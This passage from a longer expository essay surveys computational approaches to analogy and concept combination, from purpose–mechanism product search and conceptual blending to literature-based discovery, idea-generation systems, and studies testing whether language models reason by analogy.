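A search that averaged the two similarities would rank the other battery case first, with 0.98, and the suit second, with 0.40. If the search excludes every product whose mechanism similarity is above 0.5, it removes the battery case and ranks the suit first.

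The real vectors have 300 numbers each. The team took 8,500 product ideas from Quirky, a website for inventors, and paid four people per product to highlight the words describing its purpose and those describing its mechanism. For each product, a program averaged the embeddings of the most distinctive purpose words and did the same for the mechanism words. A neural network then learned to predict both averages from the full description, so it could process products nobody had highlighted.

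The team first tested the vectors on pairs of products that paid workers had labelled as analogies or not. Among the 1% of pairs that the program ranked most similar on both vectors together, 70% were labelled analogies, compared with 63% for the best word-based method. In the top 25%, the figures were 48% and 44%. These gaps are small, but the labels favoured the word-based methods because the workers had found the pairs by keyword search and often accepted products that were only superficially alike.

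In the second test, 38 people redesigned products. They worked without help for one minute, then saw 12 other products and continued for six more. In a third of the tasks, the 12 came from the new method, which grouped products by purpose and then picked a set whose mechanisms were as different as possible. In the rest, they came from a word-matching search or a random draw. When the product to redesign was a charging case, the new method found a pulley-driven suit that generates electricity, and one participant who saw its suggestions proposed a case powered by movement.

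Five graduate students judged the ideas. At least two judges rated 46% of the ideas in the new condition as good, compared with 37% for random products and 30% for word matching. With at least three judges, the figures were 38%, 22% and 21%. So word matching, which returned the most similar products, did no better than random products, and possibly worse.

The judges' rules explain some of the new method's advantage. To count as good, an idea had to use a different mechanism from the original product, and the new method chose its examples for their different mechanisms. The idea also had to be feasible and achieve the same purpose, and the random products helped less with this. The experiment had no group that worked without examples, so it cannot show whether the word-matching results helped or hindered.

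These results seem to conflict with the OpenIDEO study, in which concepts with more distant sources did worse. But the topic model in that study measured distance over a whole text, so a source could be distant because it addressed a different problem or because it solved a similar problem in an unfamiliar way. The Quirky search keeps the problem similar and allows only the solution to be distant. If this is the kind of distance that helps, a single distance score would not show the benefit.

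### From products to research papers

In 2018 Joel Chan and colleagues applied the method to research papers in a system called SOLVENT. People marked each paper's background, purpose, mechanism and findings, and a program turned the marked passages into vectors. The system found more analogies than ordinary text search did, but it depended on this manual marking. In 2022 Hyeonsu Kang, working with Chan, Hope, Kittur and Shahaf, built a search engine that scientists tried on their own research problems. They did best with papers whose problem matched theirs to an intermediate degree, and a fully automatic version was about as accurate as one that relied on human help.

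The intermediate match matters because a purpose has no single correct wording. In the tumour problem, a search for "destroy a tumour without harming healthy tissue" will find papers on cancer, while "overcome an obstacle" will match almost anything. The fortress story turns up only when the purpose is worded at a level in between, such as "deliver a strong force to a central point when each route to it can carry only a weak one". Gick and Holyoak suspected that their students failed partly because memorising the story had fixed it in their minds in too much detail. Every search query also has to be worded at some level of detail, and a person who can find the right level may already be close to the solution.

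Language models can restate a problem at several levels of abstraction and identify a paper's purpose without human annotation. They can also write an analogy directly, without searching for one. Ding, Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Fluid Transformers and Creative Analogies*, gave people analogies from other fields that a language model had written, to help them rethink a problem. The median helpfulness rating was 4 out of 5, and in about 80% of cases people changed how they stated the problem, though not necessarily for the better. Raters judged up to about a quarter of the outputs potentially harmful, mostly because of upsetting content. Because these analogies don't come from a paper, the reader has to check whether the thing being compared really works as described.

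A model that writes analogies from memory may also keep returning to the same few famous ones, which is called *mode collapse*. BioSpark (Kang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for designers who want ideas from biology. It uses the tree of life to steer a language model towards different kinds of organisms, then helps the designer adapt what it finds. People who used BioSpark had more ideas than a control group, and their ideas were rated higher in quality. Because the system also helps people adapt the analogues, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the search.

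Purpose–mechanism search suits methods and inventions better than explanations. Water flowing between two vessels has no purpose, and neither does heat moving along a bar, so a physicist looking for the cause of heat flow would have little to put in the purpose vector. The vectors also don't record what causes what. "The motor drives the pump" and "the pump drives the motor" contain the same words, so averaging their word embeddings gives the same vector. A mapping program could catch the difference if it ran on the best results, as SME does in the FAC stage. A language model could write the descriptions that Forbus and colleagues had to write by hand.

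## How can a program choose which concepts to combine?

A purpose–mechanism search starts from a problem, but a program that combines concepts may start with only a vocabulary. Even a modest vocabulary allows too many combinations to examine. 10,000 concepts form about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2) and about 167 billion triples. At one triple per second, judging them all would take a person about 5,300 years.

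At the end of the thirteenth century, the Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull tried to go through every combination of a set of concepts. His device had concentric disks marked with concepts such as goodness, power and glory, and turning them showed a new combination each time. One version used nine concepts, which form only 84 triples, so a patient person could consider them all.

Henri Poincaré, writing about mathematics in *Science and Method* (1908), thought that anyone could make new combinations and that invention lay in choosing the few useful ones. He added that the most useful combinations often join distant domains, though most such combinations are unproductive. He credited the choice to an unconscious feeling for elegance, which gives a programmer little guidance.

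Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ramón Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation*, built a modern version of Llull's device. A language model extracted 682 themes (such as "less is more"), 633 domains (such as machine translation) and 866 methods from 7,483 conference papers on AI. Choosing one of each gives about 374 million combinations. The machine picks a combination, and a language model writes it up as a research idea.

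The results depended heavily on how the program chose which elements to combine. A hundred ideas built from the most common elements scored 0.21 for diversity, below the 0.29 of two earlier idea-writing systems. A hundred built from random elements scored 0.41. However, they were also the least relevant to the papers at a later conference, scoring 0.05 against 0.18 and 0.28 for the earlier systems. Zhao and colleagues caution that diversity does not show that ideas are new or useful.

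### Merging two concepts into one

Choosing a pair is only part of the problem, because any two concepts can combine in many ways. In Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner's theory of *conceptual blending*, people match parts of two *input spaces*, find an abstract description that fits both (the *generic space*), and copy selected parts of each input into a new *blend*. The blend may have *emergent structure*, meaning features that neither input had. A blend makes its inputs into one thing, whereas water and heat remain separate in the analogy between them.

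Fauconnier, in *Compression and Emergent Structure*, illustrates this with complex numbers. In the sixteenth century, Gerolamo Cardano and Rafael Bombelli found that square roots of negative numbers were useful in calculations, although no number on the ordinary number line has a negative square. Mathematicians as late as Euler called such numbers impossible. The modern concept treats them as points in a plane:

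| Ordinary numbers | Points in a plane | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one unit to the right of the centre | size 1, angle 0° |
| −1 | one unit to the left | size 1, angle 180° |
| (nothing) | one unit up | size 1, angle 90°, called i |
| multiplication | (nothing) | multiply the sizes and add the angles |

The last row is emergent, since ordinary numbers have no angles and points cannot be multiplied. In the blend, a number of size 2 at 30° times a number of size 3 at 60° is a number of size 6 at 90°. Multiplying by i means turning by 90°, so multiplying 1 by i twice ends at −1, and therefore i · i = −1. Taking the square root of a number's size and halving its angle gives a square root of that number, so every negative number now has one.

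The rule also agrees with ordinary algebra. The number 1 + i has size √2 and angle 45°, so its square has size 2 and angle 90°, which is 2i. Algebra gives (1 + i)² = 1 + 2i + i² = 2i.

Lakoff and Núñez (2000), in *Where Mathematics Comes From*, likewise suggest that people understand complex arithmetic through the everyday idea of rotation. But Bombelli published rules for multiplying complex numbers in 1572, more than two centuries before mathematicians adopted the picture of them as points in a plane. The blend gave meaning to arithmetic that already worked, so it is better evidence of how people understand complex numbers than of how mathematicians discovered them.

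Fauconnier and Turner did not intend their theory as instructions for a program. According to *COINVENT*, by Schorlemmer, Smaill and colleagues, the theory does not specify where the inputs come from, which of their parts go into the blend, or how new structure emerges. The computer scientist Joseph Goguen supplied some of the missing mathematics. He treated each concept as a set of formal statements and mapped a smaller, shared set into both. The *colimit*, an operation from a branch of mathematics called category theory, then combines the two sets, merging the parts that the mappings match. It keeps everything in both inputs and adds nothing else.

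A program that combines two concepts often shouldn't keep every statement about both. Suppose a house is an object on land with a resident inside, and a boat is an object on water with a passenger inside. Keeping every statement would put the new object on land and on water at once. To get a houseboat, the program has to drop "on land". If it instead makes the boat the house's resident, it gets a boathouse. Goguen therefore proposed mappings that can drop some statements. *3/2-Institutions* (2017) studies the mathematics of such partial mappings. It is still unsettled which kind of colimit best represents a blend.

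COINVENT, a European research project, built on Goguen's ideas and applied them to mathematics and music. One of its examples is William Rowan Hamilton's search for numbers that would do for three-dimensional space what complex numbers do for the plane. Hamilton ended up with a four-dimensional system, the quaternions, and had to give up the rule that the order of multiplication makes no difference. In the quaternions, i · j = k but j · i = −k. Schorlemmer and colleagues describe this as an inconsistent blend that becomes consistent once the mathematician drops one statement.

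A program has to work out which statement to drop. Members of the project, Eppe, Maclean and colleagues (2018), in *A computational framework for conceptual blending*, wrote one that searches for the generic space itself, which most earlier blending programs could not do. It makes the inputs more general until they can combine without conflict, then scores the blends with computable versions of Fauconnier and Turner's criteria, such as preserving the relations that elements had in the inputs. The scores help to remove poor blends, such as a boat that carries a house as its passenger. This pruning is essential because two concepts that disagree on ten features have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible blends, if a blend can take either version of each feature or neither.

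The program reproduced several published blends and made new ones in mathematics and music. *Artificial Cognitively-inspired Generation of the Notion of Topological Group* (2021) proves that three successive blends can generate a more advanced concept, the topological group, which is a group (a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition) whose operations are continuous. The starting concepts are enriched groups, continuous functions and continuous endomorphisms (maps from a structure to itself). Someone who did not already have topological groups in mind would have had little reason to start from those three. As with SME's hand-written descriptions, a person made the most important choice before the program ran, in this case by selecting the starting concepts.

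### Connecting papers that do not cite each other

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a way to choose two concepts to combine. If some papers connect A with B and others connect B with C, but no paper connects A with C, a link between A and C is worth testing. This is the A–B–C method, and researchers call the field that grew from it *literature-based discovery*.

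In 1986 Swanson applied it to Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow so much that the skin turns white. Medical papers described several abnormalities in these patients, and a separate set of papers on diet described the effects of fish oil:

| B | In Raynaud's syndrome (A) | Effect of fish oil (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the blood | often high | lowers it |
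| Clumping of platelets | often increased | reduces it |
| Narrowing of blood vessels | excessive | reduces it |

Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, an idea nobody had proposed in print. A chain of causes connects fish oil to the disease, but the two do not resemble each other, so this combination does not rest on an analogy.

In a 1989 clinical trial, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah gave 32 patients with Raynaud's syndrome capsules of fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks and exposed them to cold. Among patients with the primary form, which has no underlying disease, cold no longer triggered an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose syndrome came from another disease did not benefit. The trial only weakly supports Swanson's suggestion, because even if the two oils worked equally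 well, chance would put at least five of the six improved patients in the fish oil group about one time in eight.

Swanson found the link by reading. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote Arrowsmith, a program that lists the terms two sets of papers have in common. Researchers have since used methods ranging from simple word statistics to language models to look for such links, as Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* recounts.

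Automating the search again produces too many combinations to examine. If a disease appears alongside 500 terms, and each of those appears alongside 500 others, there are 250,000 chains, many of them through uninformative terms such as "blood" or "patient". Word counts also ignore the direction of an effect. A drug that *thickens* the blood is linked to Raynaud's syndrome through the term "blood viscosity", just as fish oil is, but it would probably make patients worse. Swanson could tell the difference because he read the papers.

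### Plausible combinations that few people would think of

A program can also learn from past papers which concepts tend to go together, but it may then propose only what researchers would have done anyway. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, therefore score each combination separately on whether its parts fit together and on whether existing researchers are likely to think of it.

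One study used 16,068 papers about language models, published between 2017 and 2025. A language model broke each paper into short statements, each describing one technique or mechanism and why it matters. A clustering program then grouped statements that expressed the same idea, producing 273 *idea atoms*. The average paper uses 3.38 of them.

**Coherence.** A small neural network learns to predict a paper's next atom from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts words. The coherence of a set S of n atoms is the average logarithm of the probabilities:

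C(S) = (1/n) Σ log p(atom | earlier atoms)

Suppose the network gives three atoms probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2. The logarithms are −3.91, −2.30 and −1.61, and their mean, C, is −2.61. If the second and third atoms rarely appear with the first and get probabilities of 0.001 each, C falls to −5.91.

A combination's availability is its median closeness to the few authors who match it best. To measure closeness, the team collected all the atoms in the papers of each of 39,791 authors, split each author's atoms at random into two parts, and trained another pair of networks to match parts from the same author. These networks then measure how close a new combination is to each author. Using the median prevents one prolific generalist from making a combination look widely available.

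The model also worked on authors it had never seen. Artiles and colleagues took atoms that a new author had used in separate papers but never together, and hid them from the model. The model still matched the author to that unpublished combination over a wrong one about 66% of the time.

The final score is

F = (1 − β) z_C + β z_U

where z_C and z_U show how many standard deviations a combination lies above the average in coherence and in *un*availability. Suppose one combination has z_C = 1.5 and z_U = 0.5, and another has 0.8 and 2.0. With β = 0 the first wins, 1.5 to 0.8. With β = 0.7 the second wins, 1.64 to 0.80. Scoring all 3.35 million triples of atoms takes less than 15 minutes.

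Artiles and colleagues used a *temporal holdout* to test whether the scores predict anything. This kind of test gives a system only material from before a cutoff date and checks its output against what came later. Researchers also use it to test whether language models can recover published hypotheses. Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which left 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible triples. They then compared the 10,000 best-scoring triples with the 2,424 that appeared in papers from 2025.

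| | Triples found | Found, relative to chance | Never combined before 2025 | Relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence only (β = 0) | 762 | 35.9 times | 29 | 2.35 times |
| Some weight on unavailability (β = 0.4) | 453 | 21.4 times | 40 | 3.24 times |
| More weight (β = 0.6) | 31 | 1.5 times | 16 | 1.3 times |

The 35.9 comes mostly from repetition. Of the 762 triples the program found, 733 combined concepts that had already appeared together in an earlier paper. The program found 72% of the repeated triples from 2025 but only 2% of the 1,411 new ones. Even at the best setting for new triples, only one in 250 of the 10,000 suggestions came true. The sampler that writes ideas uses β = 0.7, a setting beyond the one that best predicted new triples.

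The remaining suggestions were not necessarily bad. Researchers may not have tried them, and one year is a short wait for ideas selected because few people would think of them. But the test cannot distinguish a good idea that researchers neglected from one they sensibly avoided.

The sampler's clearest advantage over asking a language model directly was variety. Artiles and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to choose a novel and feasible triple from the full list of atoms in 300 separate calls. Allowing for overlap, its answers amounted to about 57 distinct ideas, an example of mode collapse. Asking for all 300 at once raised the figure to 198. The sampler reached 225 and random choice 250. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave the sampler's ideas and those from Claude's separate calls the same average quality, 4.03, and gave random combinations 3.75. They rated only ten ideas from each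 method, so the difference could easily be chance. Claude also wrote up every method's combinations, which may have made some of the random ones seem better.

### What scientists find interesting

Artiles and colleagues stayed within one subfield of AI, but Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn's system SciMuse, described in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (PNAS, November 2026), covers nearly all of science. It uses a knowledge graph, a network of concepts in which a line joins any two that appear in the same title or abstract. The graph has 123,128 concepts and 168 million lines, drawn from more than 58 million papers. The lines connect about 2% of the 7.6 billion possible pairs, so the other 98% are technically new combinations.

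SciMuse finds the concepts in two scientists' recent papers, picks a pair, and has GPT-4 propose a joint project. GPT-4 first suggests several ways to combine the concepts, then criticises and revises them. Gu and Krenn sent the proposals to research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society, and 110 of them rated 4,451 ideas from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). Of these ideas, 24.9% received a 4 or 5, and 36.7% received a 1, the most common rating.

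Each scientist rated ideas from three sources:

| How SciMuse chose the concepts | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Pairs that a neural network expected to be highly cited | 23.3% |
| Random pairs from the two scientists' concepts | 25.2% |
| No pair; GPT-4 saw only the titles of their papers | 26.2% |

Choosing the concepts from the graph did not help. Highly cited concepts raised a pair's predicted impact but tended to lower its interest rating, so the two goals partly conflicted. Ideas also received lower ratings when the two scientists' fields were further apart. This may be because a more distant collaborator takes the project further from the rater's own work, rather than because distant combinations are less interesting.

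The graph was more useful once Gu and Krenn had the ratings and trained a small neural network to predict high ones from graph features alone. Among the five ideas the network ranked highest in each test set, 49% had received a 4 or 5, about twice the usual share. GPT-4o, which read the proposals but never saw a rating, reached 46%. The test used existing ideas, and nobody has yet used the network to choose concept pairs for new ones.

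People did no better than the models under similar conditions. Seven PhD students wrote 148 ideas from the same material, with ten minutes for each and no internet. Six group leaders, who did not know the source of any idea, gave a 4 or 5 to 29% of the students' ideas, 25% of GPT-4's and 33% of those from the newer GPT-5.2. These differences could be due to chance.

A group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has done something similar for materials science. According to the research cluster 3DMM2O, the group's language models extracted concepts from more than 200,000 abstracts, and other models predicted new combinations, many of which experts found interesting. Dumé (2026) also reports on the work in *AI could help human scientists pick promising research topics*.

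### Can models join concepts that someone else has chosen?

An unusual pair is of little use if the system cannot find a sensible way to connect it. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, tested this with a benchmark called KOMBINE. They drew random pairs of well-known things from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave them to 35 language models and 75 people recruited online. There were three tasks:

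- *Association* asks for a chain of true statements from one thing to the other. Claude Opus 5 linked radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", Vincent van Gogh and *The Starry Night*.
- *Analogy* asks for matching relations, then an invention based on them. Claude Fable 5 noted that a whale's skin hosts barnacles as a mattress's cover hosts dust mites. It then carried over the vacuum cleaner, to get a drone that grooms whales.
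- *Blending* asks for an abstract description that fits both things, then a new concept built on it. Claude Opus 4.5 combined Adam Smith with bacteria into a "market colony" that coordinates through local signals.

An answer scores zero if its facts are false, its relations do not match, or its abstract description does not fit both things. Otherwise it earns points for qualities such as surprise and originality, which depend on distances between embeddings.

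| | Valid answers, models | Valid answers, people |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 12.8% |

Both groups found blending hardest, and the models usually failed at the abstract description of what the two concepts share. This description is the same generic space that Eppe and colleagues' program had to search for. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate structure with air pockets made by living gas exchange, which fits only the bread. Once a model had a valid description, it produced a coherent blend 97% of the time.

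The comparison with people favours the models in some ways. Linking two random encyclopedia items rewards broad factual knowledge, which language models have in abundance, whereas scientists choose pairs from subjects they know. Skipped questions also counted as zero. Language models did the judging too, and when the three judges on the analogy and blending tasks agreed, they matched human opinion 75% of the time.

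About one invention in five shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair of concepts. The rate was 37% for blends and 3% for analogies, so asking several models for a blend may give less variety than it seems to.

A high score on a creativity test may also reflect general ability. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) examined four short tests in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, and two of them illustrate the problem. The Remote Associates Test gives three words, such as "cream", "skate" and "water", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("ice"). The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible.

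The researchers compared models' scores on these tests with their results on creative writing, KOMBINE and other benchmarks. They then removed the part of each benchmark result that could be predicted from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. This lowered the Remote Associates Test's correlations with creative writing from between 0.44 and 0.62 to between 0.08 and 0.28, which is too low to distinguish from chance. Its correlation with KOMBINE fell from 0.58 to 0.14. The Divergent Association Task still had correlations of 0.39 to 0.68 with creative writing after the adjustment. KOMBINE had a correlation of 0.61 with MMLU-Pro, so a model's rank on it partly reflects how capable the model is overall.

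None of the tests predicted whether a model would give varied answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. GPT-5.4 had the best score for naming unrelated nouns, yet "quasar" appeared in 39 of its 40 lists. A simple program that picks words by the distance between their embeddings scored 94 on the same task, compared with averages of 78 for people and 81 for models. Five models further trained to follow instructions scored higher than their original versions (81.4 against 77.4) but used fewer different words across 40 lists (97 against 296).

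## Do language models reason by analogy or repeat familiar patterns?

Tests like KOMBINE partly measure a model's knowledge. Psychologists who want to test analogy separately from knowledge use puzzles with almost no subject matter, such as grids of digits and Copycat's letter strings. They disagree about whether a language model that solves these puzzles has worked out how the parts relate or drew on similar puzzles from its training data.

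Two researchers in this dispute helped build earlier mapping programs. Holyoak, who designed ACME with Thagard, has argued that language models can reason by analogy, while Mitchell, who designed Copycat with Hofstadter, has argued that their ability to do so is fragile.

### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared students at the University of California, Los Angeles, with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, on four kinds of analogy problem. They invented one kind, the *digit matrix*, so that it could not have been in GPT-3's training data. The solver fills in the last cell of a three-by-three grid. For example, if the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 _, the answer is 6. Harder grids follow several rules at once or a logical rule, such as "the last cell contains every digit in the other two". The rules come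 from Raven's matrices, a widely used intelligence test made of shapes.

GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of matrix problem, though the best student solved every problem. GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students' odds when it had to write the answer, and 6.27 times when it chose from a list. If the students got half the problems right, GPT-3 would get about 65% right when writing answers and 86% when choosing them.

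GPT-3's odds of solving a letter-string puzzle were 1.76 times those of 57 students. The easiest puzzles are like Copycat's, where abc changes to abd. Harder ones double the letters, reverse them or replace them with words, as in "cold cool warm", where the answer is presumably "cold cool hot". The types of puzzle that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7 for letter strings and 0.39 for matrices. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a broad ability to solve analogies without training on them.

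Letter strings were the weak point in this argument. People had discussed them on the web for years, and Webb and colleagues had acknowledged to reviewers that GPT-3 might have trained on some. The similar pattern of difficulty for GPT-3 and people is also ambiguous evidence. People probably write out fewer solutions to hard puzzles, so a model that depended on its training text would also do worse on them.

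### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, kept the rules of the letter puzzles and shuffled the alphabet:

| Places in the alphabet | Letters |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | x y l k w b f z t |
| 10 to 18 | n j r q a h v g m |
| 19 to 26 | u o p d i c s e |

In one puzzle that uses this shuffled alphabet, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. The letters q, a, h and v are in places 13 to 16 of the alphabet and m is in place 18, so the last letter has moved forward two places, skipping g. The letters k, w, b and f are in places 4 to 7, and t is two places after f, so the answer is k w b t.

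Other answers would show where a solver went wrong:

| Answer | Rule the solver followed |
|---|---|
| k w b t | Move the last letter two places on in the shuffled alphabet |
| k w b z | Move it one place on |
| k w b h | Move it two places on in the ordinary alphabet |
| k w b m | Replace it with m |

Hodel and West gave such puzzles to 121 students at the University of Washington, who did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 solved fewer than one in ten on four of the six types of puzzle. It did much better on the other two, which involve deleting a repeated letter or sorting letters into order. Both can be solved using only the letters already in the string.

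Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the alphabet used in the puzzles by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or by replacing the letters with an ordered list of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse on the changed ones, most of all with symbols. The gap was smaller on harder puzzles, where neither people nor models did well. When the second string also differed from the first in some other way, such as running backwards, people got 36% right and GPT-3 33%.

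Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit matrices, either by moving the blank to a random cell or by replacing the digits with symbols:

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The right-hand column supports Webb and colleagues, since a model that had only learned patterns in digits should have done worse with symbols. The middle column is evidence against them, because the grid's rule is the same wherever the blank is, and a solver who has found it should be able to apply it in any position.

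The third test used stories from Gentner's experiments on memory. The solver reads a source story and chooses which of two others has the same causal plot. In Webb and colleagues' data, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when the correct story came first and 61% when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test and found that order strongly affected GPT-4 but not people. They also noticed that many of the correct stories matched the source sentence by sentence, so a solver could choose by the form of the text and ignore the plot. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this clue, GPT-4's accuracy seemed to fall more than people's, though Lewis and Mitchell were less sure of this result.

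### Counting or analogy?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet tests two abilities at once. Solving the k w b f puzzle requires seeing that the last letter moves on by a fixed amount and finding the positions of v, m and f in a list of 26 items. Language models of the time were bad at counting, so a model could understand the relation and still give the wrong letter.

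To separate the two abilities, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running computer code. GPT-4 used it to look up each letter's place, then stated the rule and applied it. It did about as well as people with the tool and much worse without it. It did equally well with a second shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues had just made up, so it cannot have remembered the answers.

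GPT-4 with code performed about as well as people, but neither did very well. Based on the errors that Webb and colleagues list, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles in which letters moved by one place and 30 of 60 in which they moved by two. It failed all 20 puzzles that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter.

Some of GPT-4's errors were reasonable. One sorting puzzle changes x k l y w into x y l k w, and the solver must apply the same change to h r q a j. The intended answer is j r q a h, which comes from sorting the letters by the shuffled alphabet. But the first change also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed a valid but unintended rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

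GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when it worked without the tool, but it wrote out its reasoning at length when it had the tool. The improvement may therefore have come from working step by step as well as from better counting.

Difficulty with counting also cannot explain all of the earlier failures. Lewis and Mitchell asked the models for the letter before or after a given letter in each altered alphabet, and the models usually answered correctly. The matrices with a moved blank don't require counting through a long list, and GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine tests. But GPT-4 with code must have found the rule in many of the puzzles, because looking up the positions of letters doesn't help without a rule to apply to them. So "it repeats what it has read" doesn't describe it well either.

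### Children and newer models

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with children and adults. All three groups solved short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, such as "if a b becomes a c, what does j k become?", and then tried the same kind of puzzle in Greek letters and in a list of symbols. Children and adults carried the method over easily, but the models did not. Children have read far less than any language model, so their success with the symbols means the puzzles cannot require much experience of similar ones. The study first circulated in late 2024, so its results probably describe models from about that time.

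*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3 matched human performance on analogies involving word meanings, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B did not.

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models 1,200 puzzles each in Hodel and West's alphabet:

| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
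|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study, people solved 51.5% of the puzzles in the right-hand column. GPT-5.4 now scores far higher than that on a test that GPT-3 mostly failed, and three of the other four models also beat the human score. Most of the models still had trouble repairing sequences. When the letters were two places apart, Kimi-K3 repaired 48% of the sequences, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%, while GPT-5.4's lowest score on any type of puzzle was 93%.

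GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it works through a problem before answering. At the lowest setting, it solved 89.3% of the puzzles in the left-hand column. This fits the idea that step-by-step work was part of what GPT-4 had lacked.

Hodel and West published this alphabet and its puzzles in 2023, so all five models may have seen them in training. That cannot fully explain the good results, because GLM-5.3 could have seen them too and did badly. But Long and colleagues tested only one alphabet, without trying Greek letters or symbols. It would be surprising if a model that solves 97% of the shuffled puzzles failed with Greek letters, but no one has yet directly compared these models with children.

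### Rules from a few examples

Results on an older test suggest that a model's failure may not be permanent. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of simple commands for neural networks to translate into actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. They trained networks on many commands but showed them "jump" only by itself. A person who knows "jump" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice", but the networks got only about 1% of such commands right. Four years later, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google prompted a language model to break each command into smaller ones and solve those first. With 14 worked examples, it translated at least 99% of the commands correctly.

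In ARC-AGI, a benchmark François Chollet introduced in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the change and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, using a great deal of computing. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026 on the second version, which came out in 2025 with harder puzzles. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games without instructions, and every leading model scored below 1% at its launch. The leading models have changed several times since then, so the launch scores are a poor guide to scores at the end of 2026.

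Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) argue in *ARCANA* that the first two versions of ARC-AGI mostly test near analogy, because the rules concern colours, shapes and positions within the grids. They designed 200 grid puzzles based on real objects and physical processes. In one, teal cells stand for ice, red cells for hot water and blue cells for cold water. Ice that touches hot water melts, and both turn into cold water. The number of blue cells afterwards equals the number of teal and red cells that combined. A solver who recognises the process as melting already has most of the rule.

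Undergraduates got 58% of their answers exactly right, with one attempt each. GPT 5.2 solved 48% of the puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro 29%, Grok 4.1 Fast 19% and Claude Opus 4.5 7%. The models had twelve attempts at each puzzle, so the comparison understates the gap. However, Chen and colleagues left the reasoning settings at their defaults, which may have lowered some models' scores, and all four models are now about a year old or more.

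Finding the right analogy seemed to help. People who described the intended object or process were more likely to fill in the grid correctly (correlation 0.39). On the pulley puzzles, Gemini always recognised the pulley and solved 67%, while GPT 5.2 never recognised it and solved none. But a solver can sometimes do without the analogy. One puzzle is based on Kepler's second law, under which the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. It can be solved without thinking of planets, by noticing that the purple area stays the same size, though only one of the six people who tried it succeeded.

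### Choosing between two analogies

Most of these tests supply one source and one target, but a scientist usually has several possible sources in mind and has to reject the ones that do not fit. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, published in the management journal *Strategy Science*, reports an experiment on this in which 199 business students and eight language models read two stories and then solved a problem.

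One story was the tumour problem with its converging rays. The other, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only from the cases that remain visible. Each participant then worked on one of two business problems. One was about supplying a factory, and the solution was to split a flow and bring it together again. The other was about staff training, and its evidence suffered from survivorship bias. Each story therefore fitted one problem and was a distraction for the other. Some participants were also told that one of the stories might help, but not which one.

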